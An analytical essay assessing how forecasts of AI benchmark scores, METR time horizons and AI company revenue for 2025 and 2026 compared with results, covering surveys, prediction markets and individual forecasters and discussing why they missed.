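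Fewer than half of the experts in the first three waves of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel were computer scientists or employees of AI companies. The panel's median expert date for the eight-hour horizon may therefore reflect the views of people who know AI mainly through its effects. The AI researchers on the panel may have given earlier dates, in which case superforecasters would have overtaken the panel as a whole but not its researchers.

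On one tournament question, about when an advanced AI system would arrive, the spread of superforecasters' medians shrank by 38% over the four months, while the spread among AI experts grew by 35%. Hadshar suggests that superforecasters may be less prone to groupthink than domain experts, but their convergence could equally come from conformity or shared evidence. There were fewer than ten AI experts and their forecasts moved further apart, so their median is a poor guide to what any of them believed.

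## Where did forecasters expect too much?

Forecasters overestimated AI most clearly on SWE-bench Verified, where a system repairs bugs in real Python projects. The AI Digest survey's median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88%, but the best score was 80.9%. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, superforecasters and AI experts both expected too little from AI.

In February 2025, 10 people answered Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* (2025), a question from Harvard's AI Safety Student Team. Their median was 94.2%, which was 13 points too high. In log odds, they were off by 1.35, a larger error than the survey's on Cybench. The middle half of their distribution ran from 90.5% to 96.9%, so even its lower edge was almost 10 points above the result. Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified*, a copy of the survey's question, had a latest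 estimate of 81.8%, but people could revise that forecast as new scores came out.

### Why did people expect 88%?

Epoch AI read respondents' explanations. Some thought that fixing bugs suited reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Others pointed out that AI companies were trying hard to raise this score. Anthropic often listed it first when announcing a model, and some people's job was to improve it. Others argued that benchmark scores usually follow an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again near the limit. OpenAI had just announced a score of about 72% for o3, which seemed to be on the fast part of the curve, so these respondents expected scores to end the year close to the limit of about 90%.

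Epoch's analyst thought all of these arguments were broadly right and found the shortfall puzzling. But none of them includes an estimate of how soon a score will arrive. Companies were already competing on the test in 2024, so the existing pace reflected their effort, and that effort was no reason to expect faster progress. The S-curve argument also puts the steep part in the wrong place. On a symmetrical S-curve, log odds rise at a constant rate, so the climb from 72% to 88% takes slightly longer than the climb from 50% to 72%, even though it covers fewer points.

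The 72% was also a misleading baseline. Binksmith and colleagues excluded it because it was a best-of-five result, and the record for single attempts in December 2024 was 62%.

This difference could account for most of the miss. Someone who started from o3's 71.7% and forecast 88% expected a gain of 16 points, or 1.06 in log odds. Starting from 62%, the same gain gives 78% if measured in points and 83% if measured in log odds. The actual score, 80.9%, lies between the two.

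However, not everyone started from o3's score of 72%. The organisers updated the survey's reference scores several weeks after it opened, and some respondents reasoned from the earlier record of 55%, held by Amazon's Q Developer Agent. Epoch thought this would have lowered the forecasts. The people who started from 72% therefore probably forecast more than 88%, and the mistaken starting score explains less of their error.

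### Was 88% within reach?

Faulty tasks can hold a score down, as they did on FrontierMath. Epoch AI had reviewed SWE-bench Verified and called its error rate relatively low, at 5% to 10%, which would allow a score of at least 90%. Between them, the models Epoch had run had solved 87% of the tasks, so a score of 88% would have required one system to do slightly better than all of them combined. Epoch's analyst doubted that faulty tasks had capped the score near 80%, and suggested that the models still fell short on some problems or that the result was partly chance.

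OpenAI's February 2026 audit of tasks that o3 often failed found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the whole test. The company carried out the audit because the record score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. If no model could solve the faulty tasks, the highest possible score was about 84%, and a forecast of 88% could not have come true.

The most common fault was a test that accepted only one particular solution. For example, one task was to make a program that draws diagrams of code take account of type hints, which are notes about the kind of data a function expects. The hidden tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the task never mentioned, so many correct solutions failed. Other tests checked for more than the task had asked. In one case the original programmers had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests covered all three although the task described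 only one.

Later models easily passed the supposed ceiling. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the company's report on the model. By September, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* listed seven models at 95% or more, led by Claude Opus 5 at 97%. Claude Opus 5 therefore failed 15 of the 500 tasks. Even if all 15 were among the 82 tasks that OpenAI had found faulty, it solved the other 67.

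Some of the rise probably comes from memorisation. The code and its later history are public, and companies train models on such code. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its engineers considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's written reasoning recalled a detail from the release notes of a later version of the software, which the tests required. Given only a task's identification number, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the original fix. But memorisation is unlikely to explain the whole rise. According to the summary of Anthropic's report, Mythos Preview's gains over the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6 (80.8%), remained after aggressive filtering for tasks the model might have memorised.

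The pattern of failures also suggests that the models of 2025 lacked ability. In Vals AI's tests, the best models from that year scored 76.4%. The table compares one of them with Claude Opus 5, grouping tasks by how long they would take a person.

| Time a person needs | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | Claude Opus 5 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 88% | 98% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 75% | 97% |
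| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 40% | 90% |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | 0% | 100% |

The older model failed mostly on longer tasks, which is consistent with it struggling with difficult work. Faulty tests may also be more common on longer tasks, since a larger change gives the tests more to check. Either way, 88% was achievable, but it came months later than the survey's respondents expected.

The size of the forecasters' error also depends on who ran the test. Vals AI gives every model the same simple tool, a command line, and measures lower scores than the companies report. The survey's forecast was almost 12 points higher than the 76.4% Vals AI measured. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that better supporting software and higher limits raised Epoch's scores significantly in February 2026. A better setup might therefore have brought the models of 2025 somewhat closer to the forecast.

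SWE-bench Verified is now of little use for comparing the best models. Epoch labels it "Flawed", and Vals AI no longer runs it on new models because scores have saturated. When OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it, it recommended a harder replacement, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI later reported that the best score on that test's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

### AI 2027's forecasts

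The scenario *AI 2027* also forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified for mid-2025, but the best score at that time was 74.5%. AI Futures Project called this progress surprisingly slow.

How slow progress was depends on the starting score. The project measured from 72%, so the scenario called for a rise of 13 points, to 85%. The actual rise was 2.5 points, about a fifth of that. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule*, a reader's check from that summer, put the record at about 65% when the scenario was published. The record then rose to about 75%, a gain of about 10 points, or half of the expected 20. If several attempts count, the scenario was nearly right, because OpenAI's codex-1 scored 83.9% when a task counted as solved if any of eight attempts passed.

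The scenario also predicted 65% on OSWorld by mid-2025. At the time, OpenAI's Operator scored 38% and a skilled person about 70%. *Checking in on AI-2027* put the record on the revised version of the test at 62% on 29 September and 70% on 3 October. The higher score came from a system that ran GPT-5 ten times on each task and chose one of the attempts. The post took the scenario's deadline to be August and concluded that the forecast came true weeks late.

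Because these forecasts did come true eventually, their errors can also be expressed in time:

| Forecast | Due | Later score above the forecast | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: 85% on SWE-bench Verified | mid-2025 | 93.9% in April 2026 | up to 9 months |
| *AI 2027*: 65% on OSWorld | mid-2025 | 70% in October 2025 | up to 3 months |
| AI Digest survey: 88% on SWE-bench Verified | December 2025 | 93.9% in April 2026 | up to 4 months |
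| Metaculus, 10 people: 94.2% on SWE-bench Verified | December 2025 | 97% by September 2026 | up to 8 months |

A delay of nine months is large for a forecast that looked about three months ahead. In April 2025, the scenario expected this progress by the middle of that year, but the progress took up to a year.

The AI Futures Project estimated that events in 2025 had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Because seven of its 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, the project averaged within each category before combining the categories. Averaging the individual predictions instead gave 75%, and their median was 84%. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the project's 2025 model, but at only 66% of the pace in the scenario's published curve. The two figures differ because the published graph contained an error.

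By mid-2026 the scenario's writers had raised their estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. Part of the increase may be because they dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions from the calculation.

### Ajeya Cotra's scorecard

Cotra, another well-informed forecaster, also made survey forecasts that were too high on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath. Cotra made these forecasts a week before OpenAI announced o3, which weakens the idea that o3's inflated score caused the scenario's overestimate on SWE-bench Verified.

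Cotra's revenue forecast, however, was too low. According to the review on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra forecast $17 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined, and the result was $30.5 billion. The starting figure of about $4.5 billion was probably too low. If the true figure was $6.4 billion, as one of Cotra's friends estimated, the same growth rate would have given about $24 billion, still more than $6 billion below the result.

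Cotra noted that this was the opposite of the conventional wisdom that people underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate how useful AI will be. However, this is one person's record on five tests, and her errors are not five separate pieces of evidence, because someone who expects rapid progress on one test usually expects it on the others.

### Updating on a slow spell

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research was also among the forecasters who publicly shared their survey answers, according to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025). At the start of 2025, Greenblatt thought very fast progress was plausible that year, which by August could have meant a 50% time horizon of eight hours, mostly saturated scores on SWE-bench Verified, and perhaps 75% to 80% on Cybench.

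Then GPT-5 came out with a horizon of a little over two hours. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt cut the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. The horizon had been doubling about every 135 days, compared with 210 days historically, but that might have reflected a single jump when o3 came out. Greenblatt expected a doubling time of about 170 days over the next two years. A reader asked whether Greenblatt was overreacting to one model, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run instead of as capable as possible.

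Progress sped up almost immediately. By the end of the year Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, more than twice GPT-5's. The best Cybench score was 82%, above the range Greenblatt had described for August, and SWE-bench Verified passed 90% the following April. The results Greenblatt had thought possible came a few months late, as did those forecast in the table.

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt nearly doubled the estimate, to just under 30% by the end of 2028, because several models in a row had beaten expectations and AI could now complete some software projects that would take a person months. It could do this only when it could easily check its own work, by writing tests, running them and correcting its mistakes. Greenblatt had expected the time horizon on these tasks to be about four times the one METR measured,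 but now put the ratio at about 20.

In a footnote, Greenblatt put the figure more exactly at perhaps 26%, almost the same as the 25% from the start of 2025. Lowering a probability and later raising it is not necessarily a mistake, because the evidence may have changed. Greenblatt's second update rested on new observations, such as the large software projects. But the first relied heavily on a few months of results and one disappointing model, and Greenblatt reversed it over the next few months. Greenblatt warned in 2026 that these guesses were unstable. During 2025, the AI Futures Project also pushed back its expected date for human-level AI.

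### Are the overestimates more than noise?

The survey's SWE-bench forecast was 7.1 points too high, an error too large to be explained by chance variation in the test. With 500 tasks and a score near 81%, the standard error is about 1.8 points. Release dates are a more likely source of noise, because the forecast could have been too low if a model had come out four months earlier.

Any common cause of the overestimates should be present where forecasts were too high and absent where they were too low. The table applies this test to forecasts for the end of 2025. For FrontierMath, it includes only respondents who answered after o3. For Humanity's Last Exam, it uses the spring Metaculus forecast and the best score without tools.

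| Test | Record when people forecast | Recent jump | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% to 72% | o3 | 7 points too high |
| FrontierMath | 24% | o3, from 2% | about 10 points too high |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27% with tools | Deep Research, from 8% | 26 points too high |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | none as sudden | 13 points too low |
| Cybench | 35% | none that respondents knew of | 20 points too low |
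| RE-Bench | 0.60 | almost none (0.61 after o3) | 0.03 too low |
| GPQA | 88.4% | none | 0.8 points too low |

High starting scores don't explain the overestimates. SWE-bench Verified started high, but FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam did not, and the forecast for GPQA, which started highest, was slightly too low. A belief that human-level AI is near doesn't explain them either, because most of the survey's respondents held that belief and still expected too little on Cybench and OSWorld.

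A recent jump in scores fits the overestimates best, since all three forecasts that followed one were too high and the other four were too low. If jumps made no difference, the three overestimates would fall on those three tests by chance about once in 35 times. This evidence is suggestive but weak. The forecasts for RE-Bench and GPQA were almost exact, so they hardly count as too low. The OSWorld record had doubled from 12% during 2024, and counting that as a jump raises that chance to about one in nine. The three jumps also came from one company within about two months, so they are closer to one event than three.

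Such errors are easier to see when the deadline is short. Expecting a score four months too early makes a one-year forecast clearly wrong, but hardly matters in a five-year forecast. Short deadlines do not cause overestimates on their own, however. The Hypermind entrants of 2021 also looked one year ahead, and their forecasts for MATH were 38 points too low.

*2025 in AI predictions* (2025) collected a dozen bold public predictions about 2025 and found that most had expected too much. It notes that people who expect AI to be impressive soon are more likely to make notable predictions about the near future. Only one of the dozen named a benchmark score. It predicted 75% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of the year, but the best score the post counted was 37.2%.

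## How are forecasts for the end of 2026 faring?

Forecasts for the end of 2025 missed in both directions, but with less than four weeks of 2026 left, most forecasts for the end of this year already look too low. Timing explains part of this difference, because scores can pass a forecast before its deadline, but it usually isn't clear that a forecast was too high until the deadline arrives.

### The AI Digest survey for 2026

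AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated their survey and closed it on 25 January 2026. The AI Futures Project announced questions about benchmark scores, company revenue, public opinion and uplift (how much AI speeds up people's work). The benchmark questions included the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and how fast METR's time horizon doubles.

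AI Digest does not appear to have published the survey's medians or number of respondents yet. The nearest substitute is a set of Manifold markets with the same questions and rules, but they are an imperfect guide to what respondents thought. By March only 24 people had traded on the index question and 63 on the time-horizon question, whereas the 2025 survey had 421 respondents. Traders could also react to models released after the survey closed.

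The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks (37 in January 2026) into one number on an abstract scale. Each value corresponds to an expected score on each benchmark, so a forecast of the index implies a forecast for FrontierMath and the others. In January the record was 154, held by Gemini 3 Pro, and it had been rising by about 15.5 points a year. March prices on Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* implied a median of about 172 for the end of the year, which would be a slightly faster rise.

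An index can remain useful after one of its tests saturates, but Epoch can change how it calculates its index. If it does, the organisers will use the newest official scores, though they may adjust them or leave the question unresolved if the scale's meaning has changed. This is a practical concern because Epoch repaired FrontierMath in June. The rules also limit computing costs to what people would charge for the same work, but nobody is likely to estimate that for 37 tests, so Epoch's published figure will probably decide the answer.

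The time-horizon question is about how fast the horizon is growing, measured by its doubling time. The organisers take every model that set a record in the 12 months up to the latest record, plot the logarithm of its horizon against its release date, and fit a straight line. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by the slope. A trader on Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* said that if METR had published nothing after Claude Opus 4.6 in February, the doubling time would have been 3.7 months.

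The March prices implied a median doubling time of about 3.9 months. Around the same time, two AI Futures Project forecasters also concluded that growth was faster than they had thought. Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). METR's November results put the doubling time at 3.6 months, so the traders were nearly right if the survey's method gives a similar figure.

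They did much worse on FrontierMath Tier 4, where their February median was about 34 points too low.

### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts

Cotra published her forecasts for 2026 on Planned Obsolescence in mid-January. She predicted a score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, almost exactly what another year of growth at the recent pace would produce. That corresponded to about 85% on FrontierMath Tiers 1 to 3, but Cotra expected a score nearer 80%, because progress tends to slow as a test approaches saturation. The best score had reached 94% by September.

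The 94% score is from the repaired edition of FrontierMath, so it doesn't prove that the index has passed 169. In log odds, a rise from the 2025 record of 40.7% to 85% is a gain of 2.1. On the sound problems alone, the 2025 record was equivalent to at most about 71%, and a rise from there to 94% is a gain of 1.9. The gain was larger if systems had earned credit on faulty problems. Based on this one test, the index is probably close to Cotra's forecast or above it.

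Cotra's median for the longest 50% time horizon was 24 hours, up from 4 hours 49 minutes. She gave a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. She explained her reasoning a month later in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). From 2019 to 2025 the horizon had doubled a little less than twice a year, and at that rate it would reach somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised this to 24 because recent growth might have been faster.

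By the time Cotra wrote that explanation, she considered the forecast much too low. METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out only two and a half months after the previous record holder. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had only 19 software tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours, and it had guessed the human time for many of its long tasks instead of measuring it. But Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 at least some of the time, and four reliably. Cotra, who now works at METR, raised her forecast to more than 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

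METR's November results suggest that Cotra's first forecast was probably too low and that her second may be too high. The newest models can finish week-long tasks, which probably implies a 50% horizon of about 40 hours. That is well above 24 hours and at the upper end of Cotra's original range. One more doubling after GPT-6 Astra's release in September would bring the horizon to about 80 hours by the end of December.

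It is also unclear what a horizon of 100 hours would mean. Cotra pointed out that several people can divide up a month-long project but can't usefully share a one-hour job such as fixing a bug. If AI agents could do the same, an AI system that handles 80-hour tasks might also complete much longer projects, and its horizon could rise very quickly. One of Cotra's colleagues proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) turned to other measures in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, partly because nobody knows how long a horizon AI would need to replace a company's programmers. They prefer to track how much AI speeds up engineers at the leading AI companies.

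### Which forecasts are settled?

Because a record score can only rise, a forecast that is too low can be proved wrong before the deadline, but one that is too high stays open until then, however unlikely it looks. Suppose 100 people forecast a score, and half will turn out too low and half too high. By October the record might have passed 30 of the low forecasts, but none of the high ones could have failed yet. Anyone who scored only the settled forecasts would find them all too low, although the group had no overall bias.

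The rules of Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* have the same effect. Traders bet on whether the horizon will pass each of several thresholds, and the market's creator can pay out on "above 12 hours" as soon as METR reports a longer horizon. Bets against "above 50 hours" can only win at the end of the year. In February the prices implied a median of about 20 hours. By June, traders in another Manifold market gave a 96% chance that the horizon would exceed 20 hours.

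The table lists forecasts for the end of 2026 and marks which are settled. The 40-hour and 7-to-8-hour figures are estimates from METR's latest results. The table leaves out the doubling time, which cannot be settled early because it can rise as well as fall.

| Forecaster and measure | Date of forecast | Forecast | Latest figure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Todd, FrontierMath Tiers 1 to 3 | August 2025 | 32% | 94% | Settled, too low |
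| Cotra, FrontierMath Tiers 1 to 3 | January 2026 | about 80% | 94% | Settled, too low |
| Manifold, FrontierMath Tier 4 | February 2026 | about 64% | 97.6% | Settled, too low |
| Median expert, LiveCodeBench Pro | late 2025 | 14% | at least 33% | Settled, too low |
| Todd, LiveCodeBench Pro | late 2025 | 23% | at least 33% | Settled, too low |
| Cotra, 50% time horizon | January 2026 | 24 hours | about 40 hours | Probably too low |
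| Manifold, 50% time horizon | February 2026 | about 20 hours | about 40 hours | Probably too low |
| Median expert, 80% time horizon | spring 2026 | 3.4 hours | 7 to 8 hours | Probably too low |
| Todd, 80% time horizon | spring 2026 | 6 hours | 7 to 8 hours | Probably too low |
| Cotra, Capabilities Index | January 2026 | 169 | due at year end | Open |
| Manifold, Capabilities Index | March 2026 | about 172 | due at year end | Open |
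| Cotra, revised 50% time horizon | early 2026 | over 100 hours | about 40 hours | Open |
| Metaculus, GPQA Diamond | October 2025 | 98.2% | 96.4% | Open |

All five settled forecasts were too low, because a forecast can be settled before the deadline only if the record passes it. The share of all forecasts that the record has passed is more informative, since without any bias it should stay below about half until the deadline. The record has definitely passed five of the 13 and has probably passed nine. If the estimates from METR's results are right, forecasters expected too little progress, and timing alone can't explain the pattern. Several of the forecasts concern the same test, so the evidence is weaker than nine separate misses would be.

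Some high forecasts may never be settled. In Redwood Research's post on large software projects, Ryan Greenblatt expected that by the end of 2026 AI would have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. METR's tasks are far too short to test this.

Forecasters can avoid the timing problem by choosing earlier deadlines. Metaculus asked for the best score on SWE-bench Verified as of 30 April 2026. The 258 forecasters predicted 84.7%, which was 1.7 points above the official result of 83%. But Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview that month, so the official result presumably came from a source that did not include it. If that score had counted, the forecast would have been about nine points too low.

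Another way to judge a forecast is to compare actual progress with the pace it implies. The AI Futures Project does this for its *AI 2027* scenario, and in July a preliminary update raised its estimate of actual progress from 65% to about 75% of the predicted pace. Cotra's original forecast implied that the time horizon would double about every five months. The estimated rise to 40 hours by September is three doublings in about eight months, nearly twice that pace.

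### Benjamin Todd's review

In October 2026, Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that those of superforecasters and the public were the furthest too low, followed by those of AI experts, while company leaders' were slightly too high. The review covered a large survey of AI researchers, *AI 2027*, public statements by company leaders and Todd's own forecasts. Todd had published an article in March 2025 that argued there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030 and extended several trends to the end of 2026. Todd judged that about three of its figures were on track and three or four were too low. The review also compared Todd's forecasts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel with those of the other panelists. Three of Todd's forecasts were consistent with the ranges Todd had given, but the other two, for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, were much too low.

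These seem to be forecasts that Todd had made or followed, not a systematic sample. Forecasts that AI beat by a wide margin are easier to remember than ones that were about right, so this selection could exaggerate the errors. Todd also had some stake in the conclusion, since critics had accused Todd of believing company hype in the 2025 article. But Todd admitted making the same mistake as the other forecasters.

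The groups' ranking doesn't hold on every question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey on the 80% time horizon, the median superforecaster was slightly closer to the result than the median expert. The superforecasters' revenue forecast does support Todd. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had already reached $100 billion by July.

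Timing may also have affected the comparison between company leaders and everyone else. In October, the panel's forecasts for the end of 2026 could be proven too low, if scores had already passed them, but not too high. Leaders often make predictions about the next few months, so many of theirs had already come due and could be judged too optimistic. Todd's description of these predictions as only slightly too optimistic is also generous, since he observed that what leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18 months, or up to three times as long.

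Two of Todd's comparisons avoid the timing problem because the forecast dates had already passed. Most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would have annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, while Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Both comparisons support Todd's view that people expected too little, but neither involves benchmark scores.

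The largest error in the review was about mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that AI had solved one. Todd had given a 7% chance of this by the end of 2027, partly because solving FrontierMath problems, whose answers are already known, seemed a long way from producing new ideas. In January 2026, Cotra had also thought AI was unlikely to be able to write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal by the end of the year. By October, AI had solved hundreds of open problems.

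The only panel forecast Todd thought might prove too high was a median of $225 billion for the leading AI companies' annualised revenue at the end of 2026. Like the high benchmark forecasts, it can't be checked until the year is over.

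## Why did forecasts miss, and would a trend line have done better?

People who forecast a benchmark score usually take the current record and add a gain. The record may be out of date or come from a generous test. They may base the gain on an unusually slow or fast period, or measure it on a misleading scale. A trend line replaces the guessed gain with a calculated one, but someone still has to choose where the line starts.

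### Points and log odds

Todd blamed the forecast of 32% on FrontierMath partly on thinking in percentage points. The Epoch Capabilities Index shows why this can mislead. Epoch AI fits a logistic curve to each benchmark's scores. On such a curve, a model with index value *x* has an expected score *p* given by

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a*(*x* − *b*),

where *b* is the index value at which a model scores 50% and *a* is the steepness of the curve. If the best index value rises by the same amount every year, the log odds on each benchmark also rise by a constant amount, and scores on benchmarks with steep curves saturate quickly. Steady progress is therefore a straight line in log odds and an S-curve in points.

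When the log odds of a test's best score rise steadily, forecasts that repeat the last gain in percentage points are too low near the bottom of the scale and too high near the top. For example, if the best score is 2% and its log odds rise by 1.5 a year, the next five yearly scores are 8%, 29%, 65%, 89% and 97%. A forecaster who saw the rise from 2% to 8% and added another six points would predict 14%, half the true 29%. One who saw the rise from 29% to 65% and added another 36 points would predict 101%, when the true score is 89%.

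Several misses fit this pattern. The forecasts for MATH in 2021, for the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro and for FrontierMath before o3 all started from scores below 10% and were too low. The SWE-bench Verified forecast started above 50% and was too high. But the scale can't explain the miss on Cybench, where scores were near the middle. Respondents expected a little over half of the record's actual gain on either scale (27 of 47 points, and 1.1 of 2.1 in log odds).

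### Where does the line start?

At the end of 2025 the best FrontierMath score was 40.7%. The simplest trend forecast for the end of 2026 repeats the previous year's gain in log odds. If 2025 started at 2%, the log odds rose from −3.89 to −0.38, a gain of 3.52. Adding the same gain again gives 3.14, which corresponds to a score of 96%. Other starting scores give very different forecasts:

| Score at the start of 2025 | Gain in log odds | Forecast for the end of 2026 |
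|---|---|---|
| 2%, the record before o3 | 3.52 | 96% |
| 18.7%, Epoch's highest for o3 | 1.09 | 67% |
| 24%, OpenAI's figure for o3 | 0.78 | 60% |

The best score reached 94% by September, so the line from 2% proved far more accurate than the line from 24%. In January 2026, a forecaster could have justified starting from either score. The 24% was the announced record on 1 January 2025. The 2% was six weeks older, but it came from Epoch, as did the 40.7%. Epoch measured o3 only after its release in April, and a line that starts from that date gives 76% instead of 67%. The choice of starting score changes the forecast by up to 36 points.

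The June 2026 repairs complicate the comparison. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that they raised scores across the board but left the ranking of models much the same. GPT-5.2 scored 40.7% on the old edition, and Epoch AI apparently now gives it 67% on the corrected one. If the faulty problems had lowered every earlier model's score by the same proportion, the 2% would become about 3% and the 24% about 40%. The lines from those two scores would then reach 99% and 86%, with the September record between them. The faulty problems therefore explain much of why the line from 24% fell short. This correction is rough, and nobody could have made it in January, when Epoch had not yet found most of the errors.

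Wrong starting scores also affected the AI Digest survey. The starting score was too low for Cybench and too high for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, and the forecasts missed in the same directions. The wrong starting scores explain most of the miss on SWE-bench Verified, about half on FrontierMath and at most half on Cybench. On OSWorld, the starting score was correct, but the forecast was still 13 points too low.

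The survey's revenue question also gave an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculated that even respondents who expected revenue to triple would have forecast only about $19 billion if they had been given the correct one.

### Did progress speed up?

Forecasts may also have missed because the pace of AI progress changed. Epoch AI looked for such a change in the Capabilities Index, using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It kept the 17 that had set a new record and compared a single straight line through them with two lines joined at a break. It tried 5,000 dates for the break, and 8 April 2024 gave the best fit. The record rose by about 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year afterwards.

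Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch compared them on two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. Two lines scored better on both. When Epoch redrew the data at random 2,000 times, two lines beat a single line in 90% of the samples on one criterion and about 80% on the other. The size and date of the change are much less certain. The 90% interval for the speed-up was 1.3x to 3.1x, and the interval for its date was March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch did not test whether smooth acceleration would fit as well as a sudden change. METR's time horizon showed a smaller speed-up, of about 40%, from October 2024.

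Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a test closer to real forecasting. It fitted eight kinds of curve to early data, measured how well each predicted the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures: the Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It is based on WeirdML, a coding test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools.

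Separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions on the first three. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other curves did nearly as well, so Epoch could not give a precise growth rate. The evidence also comes mainly from programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and companies can easily train models on the results. Progress may not have sped up as much in other areas.

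Forecasters in January 2025 had much less evidence. Only five of the 17 records fell between the April 2024 break and the close of the AI Digest survey. The earlier records did not suggest a speed-up either, since the top score rose only from GPT-4's 125.8 in March 2023 to 127.3 in April 2024. Then o1 reached 142.3 in December 2024. At the old pace, the record would have reached 140.5 by then if projected from GPT-4, which is within o1's margin of error, but only 133 if projected from the April 2024 record. A forecaster could therefore reasonably see o1 either as AI catching up after a slow year or as the start of faster progress.

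Todd's earlier forecasts often fell halfway between the two trends. The table shows the value each trend would have produced. The forecasts for 2026 start from 155, GPT-5.2's value on Epoch's current scale, which differs slightly from the earlier scale.

| Pace assumed | End of 2025, from 142.3 | End of 2026, from 155 |
|---|---|---|
| Old pace, 8.3 points a year | 151 | 163 |
| Halfway between | 155 | 167 |
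| Faster pace, 15.5 points a year | 158 | 171 |
| Best score reached | 154 | 173 so far |

The halfway forecast was almost exact for 2025. For 2026, it was already six points too low by early December, and even a forecast based on the faster pace was too low. Todd admitted he had given too little weight to the chance that progress would speed up again. Epoch AI's figure of 173 is above both Cotra's forecast of 169 and the Manifold median of about 172, provided the survey's organisers accept the current scale.

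A speed-up cannot explain every miss. It should have made all the survey's forecasts too low, but the one for SWE-bench Verified was too high, as were the FrontierMath forecasts made after o3.

### Tests built from questions that models fail

Benchmark designers usually want their tests to last, so they choose questions that current models get wrong. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, for example, rejected questions that leading models could answer. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI suspects that the tests the best models do poorly on also get the most attention. If so, forecasting questions will tend to be about tests near the bottom of the S-curve, where years of progress may add only a few points and the steepest part is still to come.

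Forecasts that start from very low scores are fragile. The same gain of 3.5 in log odds takes a score of 1% to about 25%, and a score of 3% to about 51%. On a test with 290 problems, those starting scores differ by about six correct answers, so luck on a handful of problems can double the forecast. A new test also has too few scores to fit a trend line. When the AI Digest survey opened, FrontierMath was less than a month old and had one published record.

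Large misses seem more likely when scores start near zero, but they can be in either direction. Forecasts were 38 points too low on MATH in 2021 and about 30 points too low on FrontierMath before o3. On Humanity's Last Exam, where the best model had scored 8%, Metaculus forecasters were 26 points too high in the spring of 2025, probably because they expected another sudden jump.

### Problems that some model has already solved

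A forecaster can also count the problems that any model has solved at least once. By October 2025 the best single run on FrontierMath had solved 29% of the problems, but 57% had been solved by at least one model in at least one run. Epoch AI argued that the second figure was a better guide to the near future, because later models are likely to solve reliably what current models solve occasionally. The method only works on tests where guesses are almost never right. FrontierMath qualifies because most of its answers are large numbers or complicated expressions.

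Epoch then asked how far the 57% could grow without better models. It ran GPT-5 on the whole test 32 times. One run solved 29% of the problems, four runs together solved 39%, and all 32 solved 46%. Each doubling of the number of runs added about one point less than the doubling before, so the share solved seemed likely to level off below 50%. As a check, Epoch gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, and the model solved none. But 100 attempts can be too few for problems barely within the model's reach. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, it needs about 700 attempts for an even chance of success.

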